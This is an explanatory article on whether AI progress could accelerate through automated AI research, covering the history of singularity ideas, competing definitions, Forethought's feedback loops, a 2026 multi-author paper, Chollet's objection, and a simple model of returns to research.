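# Rapid acceleration in AI progress, and whether books on AI underweight it

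## What singularity, intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement mean

Rapid acceleration in AI progress is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve at a rising rate because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by theorists and science-fiction writers. By September 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Some researchers now expect years of progress to happen in months, while others expect a modest speed-up that soon fades. A narrower dispute is whether books about AI give the possibility less weight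 than it deserves.

People use these terms loosely. A technological singularity is a point beyond which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. An intelligence explosion is a burst of AI progress driven by AI itself. Most authors propose that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more.

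### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

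In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that much of Good's argument rests on an unstated step, that the better machine can design a still better one, and so on. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not follow if improvements get harder to find as research advances, or if the work has to wait for something that intelligence alone cannot supply, such as computing power.

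Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did the most to popularize the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could happen: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do the same together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain. Vinge called the event a singularity because people could not foresee what would follow it. Once greater minds than ours drive progress, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he still had ordinary technical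 progress in mind.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, predicted a singularity for different reasons. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Kurzweil argued that in both, each stage supplies the methods that produce the next, so the pace rises. As a method succeeds, people also put more resources into it, which raises the pace again. A single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it. His evidence was the spacing of major steps from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. In this account, superhuman AI is one late product of a much older trend. Evidence about how AI companies do research therefore bears directly on Good's argument, while Kurzweil's depends on whether anyone can measure "progress"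 over such long periods at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of machine superintelligence, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that people conflate these ideas. He wrote that their mild forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. For example, extending today's curves smoothly to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what greater minds will do. It also contradicts Good, since progress should depart from the old curve once faster minds are driving it.

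### Four claims that people run together

The current debate is easier to follow if we separate four claims: that progress is fast, that it is accelerating, that the acceleration sustains itself, and that growth is singular. A person can consistently accept the first and reject the other three.

A measure of AI capability that doubles every four months will double six times in two years, making it 64 times as large. That growth is fast by almost any standard, but it isn't accelerating, because each doubling takes the same amount of time. Similarly, the economist Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians in about three years, and that the people who argue about intelligence explosions don't count this as one.

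Acceleration means that the doubling time shrinks. If a quantity first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then about 3.2), it grows more than 400-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if the doubling time stays at four months. After one year, though, the difference is only about 10-fold against 8-fold, which noisy measurements could easily hide, so early acceleration is hard to tell from steady growth. Kurzweil's figures give a historical example, in which computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

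"Rate" can mean either the absolute amount of progress per year or the percentage growth per year. Any exponential curve gets steeper in absolute terms, even when its percentage growth is constant, and Kurzweil often means no more than this when he writes of acceleration. His best-known line is that the twenty-first century will see some 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), calculates that this amounts to constant growth of about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. The acceleration that matters for AI is a rise in the growth rate itself, which Kurzweil also claims is happening.

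Acceleration can also come from outside inputs. If companies began to expand their stock of chips twice as fast, AI progress would probably speed up, then slow again when the money ran short. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems are sufficient to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model). The test is whether the doubling time would still shrink if companies kept their staff and chips fixed. No company has tried this, so researchers have to estimate the answer from models of the research process. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI had probably not reached this condition. They add that a system could meet it temporarily.

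The strongest claim is that growth is singular, meaning that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The shrinking series above does this because its doubling times add up to 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. If no doubling can take less than, say, a week, growth may become extremely fast but the quantity never reaches infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Most modellers who use such curves think that reality will depart from them before the critical date, but that the curves may still fit an important part of the path better than an ordinary exponential does. Kurzweil's singularity is not singular in this sense, since he wrote that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

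### Definitions that conflict

Authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. For Cunningham and colleagues, it means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is singular growth. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady" progress of the last few years. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since reported an acceleration inside Anthropic that began in late 2025.) Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the 25 researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* a third definition, in which each AI system builds a more advanced one, faster and better than the last time, capabilities grow exponentially, and past a certain point the process no longer needs human intervention.

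If AI systems, with people still directing them, made five years of progress in six months and then stalled, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would not, because nothing went to infinity, and the definition in the interviews would also exclude it, because people were still in charge. Saying that an intelligence explosion is unlikely is therefore close to a truism under the infinite definition, but a substantial forecast under the one Chan and colleagues use. Their definition is more useful for most purposes, since a tenfold speed-up would matter even if growth stayed finite.

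Writers also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Cunningham and colleagues note that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the first tools, while Favaro and Clark (2026) restrict it to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord deliberately uses it very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly die out. By his definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but that doesn't show whether progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

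"Singularity" has become the most loosely used of these terms. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk posted much the same that week. Two months earlier Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its "foothills". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, sets these remarks beside a 2025 essay in which Altman described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. In October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026). The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports an objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that none of the chief executives had defined the word.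 The objection seems right. The statements show that people close to the work expect very large changes, but they give no doubling time or anything else an outsider could check.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Forecasts often blur the distinction between timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is when a capability arrives, such as the year when AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Takeoff speed is how fast AI advances after that. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which is a claim about timelines. They also argue that automated research could then compress years of progress into months, which is a claim about takeoff speed.

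The date when AI matches human researchers doesn't determine how fast it improves afterward. AI could match them in 2028 and then improve only a little faster than before, because experiments would still take time to run. Or it could match them in 2045 and far surpass them within a year. In their long-running debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expected very fast change eventually, but they disagreed over whether it would come suddenly from a single self-improving system or more gradually across the whole economy.

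Evidence on one question is therefore weak evidence on the other. Good's date was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that doesn't affect his reasoning about what such a machine would do. The same will be true for Vinge if 2030 passes without one. Smith applies the distinction to policy. He argues that if some threshold sets off an intelligence explosion, halving the speed of AI progress would only move the date, say from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. His argument depends on the slowdown not changing the takeoff itself. People who favour slowing down would dispute that, because they hope to use the extra years to make the takeoff safer.

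### What goes into AI progress

Claims about acceleration are ultimately about inputs, which are usually divided into hardware and software. Hardware means the number and quality of chips. Software, as Chan and colleagues broadly define it, covers the data, algorithms, code and working methods of AI research.

Chips supply compute. Developers use training compute to produce models, experimental compute to test research ideas in trial runs, and inference compute to run finished models, including those that help with research. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these uses.

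Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same result with half the compute. As a simple measure, they use the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year. They caution that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice and whether a gain depends on the scale of training.

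Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Because efficiency also rises, models can improve faster than the chip supply grows. If a developer quadruples its training compute in a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, its effective compute grows tenfold.

Models learn from data, which for years was mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and programming, developers now rely more on data that models generate. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results. This helps less in fields without a quick and reliable check, such as much of biology.

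The remaining input is the labour of researchers, who think of new methods, write the code, choose the experiments and interpret the results. Until recently, humans did all of this work. AI systems can now do part of it, and each software improvement can be used in further research almost at once, whereas factories usually take years to deliver better hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* therefore distinguishes an explosion that software improvements could drive alone from two slower kinds, one that would also need AI to improve chip designs and one that would need it to improve chip production as well.

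## The argument that automating AI research would speed up AI

Good went straight from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion of intelligence. Recent versions of the argument fill in the steps between by treating AI research as a job, and asking what would happen if AI systems joined the workforce that does it. They rest on four premises:

1. AI systems will come to do most or all of the work of AI research.
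2. Companies can copy these systems and run them fast, so the effective research workforce will grow from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions.
3. More research labour produces better AI.
4. Better AI enlarges the workforce again, by enough to outrun the rising difficulty of further improvements.

The first three premises are enough for a speed-up, but whether progress then keeps accelerating through its own feedback depends on the fourth. One can therefore consistently expect automated research to help a great deal and still reject an intelligence explosion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes this position, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

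### What would refute each premise

All four premises are empirical, but nobody can test them fully until a company has automated its research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call a system that could do this an "AI System for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA. It could replace any remote research and development (R&D) worker at a leading AI company. It would choose the research questions, design the experiments, write the code and test the resulting systems.

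There are reasons to expect AI research to be one of the first jobs that AI systems can do. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, AI companies hold unmatched data on their own workflows, and a company that automated the work would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) adds that many of an AI researcher's tasks would take a person only a few hours. He puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

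According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see today's use of AI as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see people using AI tools in work that people still drive. It would count against the premise if, for many years, AI systems kept improving at programming but people still had to choose the problems and judge the results. Even a small human share of the work could limit the speedup. If people still had to do a tenth of the work on every project, moving all researchers to that tenth would raise output at most tenfold.

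The figure of millions of researchers in premise 2 comes from a calculation by Chan and colleagues. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Because either input could easily be wrong, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

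Eth and Davidson reached a similar number by reasoning that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. They estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this figure would reach many millions within a few years. But they also noted that the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. That is no more than the existing workforce of human researchers at the frontier, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts at under 10,000. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts something in between, with each leading company's effective workforce growing to tens and then hundreds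 of thousands within a year or two.

The initial size of the automated workforce is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If it started small, it might soon grow, because efficiency gains would make each copy cheaper to run. The premise would fail if expert-level systems stayed too expensive to run in large numbers, or if the copies mostly repeated one another's ideas and mistakes.

Chan and colleagues support premise 3 with a thought experiment in which today's researchers are ten times fewer or ten times slower, and AI progress probably slows dramatically. That seems right, but it supports the premise less than it appears to, because researchers and chips have to work together. Removing most of the researchers would leave chips idle, but adding ten times as many might only make them wait longer for the same chips. The historical record doesn't show how much extra researchers alone would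 help either, because AI companies increased their research staff and their computing power during the same years. A cleaner test would be for a company to multiply its research labour while holding its chips fixed. If algorithmic efficiency hardly rose any faster, premise 3 would be false in the sense that the argument needs.

Premise 4 compares two rates, so it can fail even if the earlier premises hold. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles their effective numbers. If each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, doublings will take longer and longer, and progress will slow. If each takes less than twice as much, progress will accelerate. Researchers summarize this balance in a single number, the returns to research, and estimates of it differ. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback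 loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress even without a self-sustaining loop.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

The four premises describe a loop in which AI improves software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought distinguishes this loop from two others that involve chips.

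In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. The developer trains a new model with these improvements and uses it to continue the research. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on particular tasks, and this takes much less time.

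In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them), and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Better designs let the same number of factories produce more computing power, which developers use to train and run better AI. Manufacturers first have to fit the new technology into their factories and print a stock of new chips, which takes many months.

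In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots would make more chips. They would have to mine and transport the raw materials, and build and operate the factories. The extra chips would support more and better AI, which would design better robots and build more factories. This loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects companies to automate the loops in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and the AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves. Chip research is harder to automate because the experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to apprentices at companies that don't build AI. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

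The three kinds of explosion build on one another, because an earlier loop would probably keep running when a later one started. A software explosion needs only the first loop, what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The table gives Forethought's March 2025 estimates, which it describes as very rough.

| Kind of explosion | Work that AI has to take over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for effective compute to grow |
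|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a model | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% | About 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus the physical work of making chips | Years, to build factories | About 90% | About 10^23-fold |

The probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the relevant work, and they don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how far growth is estimated to go before reaching physical limits. The full-stack estimate assumes that the energy comes from Earth.

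Each added feedback loop makes acceleration more likely but slower to begin. Showing that the software loop is too weak would therefore rule out only the fastest route. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, neither software nor chip technology is enough, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerates until effective compute doubles in months or less. In another, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then stalls, and the slower loops take over later.

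Most of the current argument is nevertheless about software, because its loop is the shortest and AI companies are already automating the work. It also needs no new factories, so it could run inside a single company on chips the company already owns, where outsiders would find it hard to notice. As Eth and Davidson point out, most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for systems trained above a certain amount of compute. Rapid software progress would soon make such thresholds obsolete. The software loop is also the most disputed, since Forethought itself puts its chances at no better than even.

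### The paper of September 2026

The argument gained much more prominent support on 28 September 2026, when 22 authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's reasoning.

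Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over most of AI R&D in the next few years, and think it might take over all of it, but they say only that an explosion "could" follow. They see a coherent pathway to one that is consistent with the evidence. They think AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the necessary threshold but is probably approaching it. They give no overall probability.

They name four things that work against the feedback: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They report that the evidence on compute is mixed and that they have no direct evidence on how much the slow processes would matter. They estimate that if none of these got in the way, and the returns to research stayed as high as recent estimates suggest, then about a year and a half after full automation, a year's worth of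 progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The news coverage was less cautious. Olson (2026) wrote in the Axios report *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the authors say self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but later explained that the authors consider it far from certain.

Chan and colleagues worry that if AI progress accelerates, dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses could arrive faster than defences, people could lose control of AI systems they no longer understand, and a small lead in AI could give one company or state decisive power. They want governments to prepare before the evidence is conclusive, because laws take years to write. They set out three priorities.

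- The first is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Developers would report to governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Auditors might work inside the companies, much as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
- The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Examples include safety requirements for continued development, the ability to pause particular work in data centres, and international agreements that each side can verify. In their summary, Chan and colleagues also mention a speed limit on the growth of capabilities.
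- The third is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, better defences against biological attack, and legal safeguards on how governments themselves use AI.

They acknowledge that such powers could be abused, since a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company but its favourite. The reporting requirements seem easiest to justify, because they would be useful even if the argument is wrong. For example, researchers need figures on how companies divide their spending to estimate the returns to research.

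### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Six weeks later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a different case for premise 1 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

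Patel argues that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers, and mathematics is his main example. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he writes that by the autumn of 2026 a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Competitive programming followed a similar course. Patel thinks that AI research can be checked in the same way, since a researcher can try a change and measure whether the model improves. He also thinks that much progress in both fields comes from great persistence and from combining existing ideas, and that today's systems are good at both.

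Patel also says that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and don't stop at night or on weekends. Working at that speed for 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, they would do 42 times as much work, which he puts at roughly 50. This speedup applies to reading, thinking and writing code, but it doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

The comparison with mathematics is strongest for problems such as making a program run faster on the same chips, where a test takes minutes and the result is clear. It is weaker for ideas about how to build much better models, because a small experiment may give the wrong impression of what will happen at full scale, whereas a computer can verify a formal proof conclusively. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which gives large gains when training compute is high but relatively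 small gains when it is low. A system that learned only from small experiments might have overlooked it. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large ones, and better methods might let them do so for more results.

Patel discusses an even harder case in the introduction to *Terence Tao*, his interview with the mathematician. He points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, at first made less accurate predictions than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced. Confirming that Copernicus's idea was better took far longer than any training process could run. If the next large advance in AI is of this kind, practice on checkable problems won't be enough to find it.

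Some readers objected that AI does nothing so impressive in their own jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he has long argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He also rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work. His argument requires AI to be exceptionally good at AI research, but AI could still be mediocre at other jobs.

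### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its situation. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture, and most of what people can do comes from the tools and knowledge of their civilization. He asked whether a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. If the environment is what limits intelligence, designing a better brain will achieve little by itself.

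Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and that none of them has improved explosively. Science is the closest example, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for research. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his view progress has been roughly linear, because the easier discoveries in each field run out and larger groups are harder to coordinate.

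Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which suggests that a better brain can matter enormously. Human brains produced human civilization, and chimpanzees who grow up in it do not become scientists. This is a good answer to the claim that brains matter little, but it doesn't show that the environment isn't a limit.

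AI research depends mostly on chips, code and data, so a system in a data centre has direct access to what it is studying, unlike a system studying cells or economies. The first half of Chollet's objection then becomes a question of whether the company has enough computing power for its experiments. That part of the objection is stronger against the idea that an intelligence explosion would produce superhuman ability in every field. A system might become far better at building AI but still have to learn medicine or engineering through slow real-world experience, and there may be no way to practise for that inside a data centre.

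His point about diminishing returns is harder to answer, and people who expect an explosion accept much of it. Chan and colleagues agree that fields such as drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, but they argue that automated research would supply that labour far faster. They estimate that, with full automation, today's efficiency improvements alone would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

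Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit. Cunningham and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold. That is a steady rise of a little more than one doubling of efficiency a year, but exponential growth in efficiency itself. Chollet's description of science could fit the same curve. In the past, though, a growing supply of people and money from outside kept such curves rising. Without that supply, automated researchers would have to improve software fast enough to provide the extra research labour their next improvements required.

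## When feedback grows, holds steady or fades

A two-equation model is enough to work out when automated researchers could provide that extra labour. It assumes that AI systems already do all the research and that the company's stock of chips is fixed.

### The simplest model

Let S be the level of software, meaning the number of AI researchers of a given quality that the company's chips can run. If a new method halves the computing power that each copy needs, S doubles. An improvement that makes each copy think better also counts as a doubling if it adds as much to the research as twice the copies would. Let Q be cumulative research effort, the total of all the research work that has gone into the software so far. We can choose the units so that S and Q both equal 1 at the moment when AI takes over. The first equation links software to effort:

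S = Q^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, or how many times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples S. If r is 0.5, effort has to quadruple before S doubles. The second equation gives the rate at which effort accumulates:

dQ/dt = kS

Here dQ/dt is the effort added per month, and k is a constant that depends on the number and speed of the company's chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers, who add effort twice as fast.

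Substituting the first equation into the second gives dQ/dt = kQ^r. If r is exactly 1, effort grows by a constant percentage each month, which is exponential growth, and S grows with it. For any other r the solution is:

Q = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

If r is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks as time t passes and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k). At that date Q and S become infinite, so growth is singular. If r is below 1, the expression grows instead. Software keeps improving without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

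To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the workforce also doubles each time, which halves the time needed for a given amount of work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. This ratio is about 0.89 for r = 1.2 and about 1.35 for r = 0.7.

| r | New work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth if the first doubling takes one month |
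|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 13-fold in a year |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | About 46-fold in a year |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | About 4,100-fold in a year |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | Infinite after about 9 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | Infinite after about 3.4 months |

Singular growth need not be sudden. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The next takes 10.7 months, the one after that 9.5, and the infinite series adds up to about 110 months, or a little over nine years. The acceleration is mild for the first half of that time. After 55 months software is 64 times as good, compared with about 24 times if it had kept doubling once a year. The next 64-fold improvement takes 27 months and the one after that 14. If the first doubling takes one month instead of 12, everything happens 12 times as fast and the series ends after about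 nine months.

The returns to research therefore determine whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows, and the length of the first doubling determines how much calendar time this takes. Eth and Davidson estimated in their 2025 report for Forethought that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They guessed that a large automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If it did, even fading growth would be fast for a while. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. By their very rough comparison, that is similar to what AI companies were then gaining each year from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

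An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth near that threshold by adding barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

The model does not account for the duplicated work that results when many researchers attack the same problem at once. It also treats r as constant, although r must eventually fall to zero, because there is presumably a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. In its basic form, it describes a growing number of researchers who don't become more intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also work to make their successors more intelligent.

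### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by assuming that human research follows the same equation. If software doubled twice while cumulative human effort doubled once, r was 2.

Much of the data in Eth and Davidson's report comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and arrived at a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. Its preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

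The same approach gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method) and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. For systems that learn by trial and error, it gave 1.6 for how efficiently they use training data. Eth and Davidson consider all of these less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. They divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4, but they trust this estimate very little.

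Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that these figures leave out. Better training methods multiply the benefit of improvements that developers make after training, which might up to double r. Some new capabilities don't show up as efficiency gains, and counting them might double r again. These adjustments brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, they cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

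That range includes almost every outcome the model allows, from software improving by the same absolute amount each month to software becoming infinite within four months of a doubling that takes one month. The estimate supports taking an explosion seriously, but it can't show that one is likely, because the two large upward adjustments and the downward one are all matters of judgement.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

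How much less likely depends on how fast the difficulty rises. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) shows that research productivity has fallen sharply in many industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. By the time the paper was written, sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about twenty times over some four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times. The ratio is nearly 5, so r for chips was far above 1 even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Eth and Davidson report similar values, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although they suspect that both are somewhat too high.

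Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table above, even those where growth is singular. Chip design had a high r, but its progress did not explode, because people, not chips, did the research.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

The value of r depends on what counts as effort. Suppose that software improves fourfold while the number of researchers doubles and total research spending quadruples. Then r is 2 if effort is measured by the number of researchers, but 1 if it is measured by spending. Neither measure is obviously right. Headcounts leave out computing power and count a newcomer the same as a leading scientist, while spending includes the cost of chips, which a company relying on software alone could not keep adding.

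Measuring the improvement in software is no easier. The workforce in the model grows when AI takes less compute to run, but most of the data, including Epoch AI's on image recognition, are about how much compute it takes to train. Training and running efficiency often improve together, but they needn't. Gains in capability are also hard to quantify. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training an existing model to hold a useful conversation. Nobody knows how many doublings of software that improvement was equivalent to.

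The historical data also do not separate the contribution of researchers from that of their growing supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Their results suggested that it was a good substitute under one model and a poor one under another.

All this matters more because the central estimates are close to 1, so an error that would be tolerable in most economic work is enough to change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, call for experiments on the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A much cheaper substitute would be for a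 company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Generation time

In the two-equation model, each improvement enlarges the workforce the instant someone discovers it. Real feedback comes in steps, because a developer has to build and train the better system before it can contribute. In an August 2026 paper, Ord works out what difference these steps make. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

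Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own sound from a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps too short to matter for most purposes. In AI research, a step can last months or even years.

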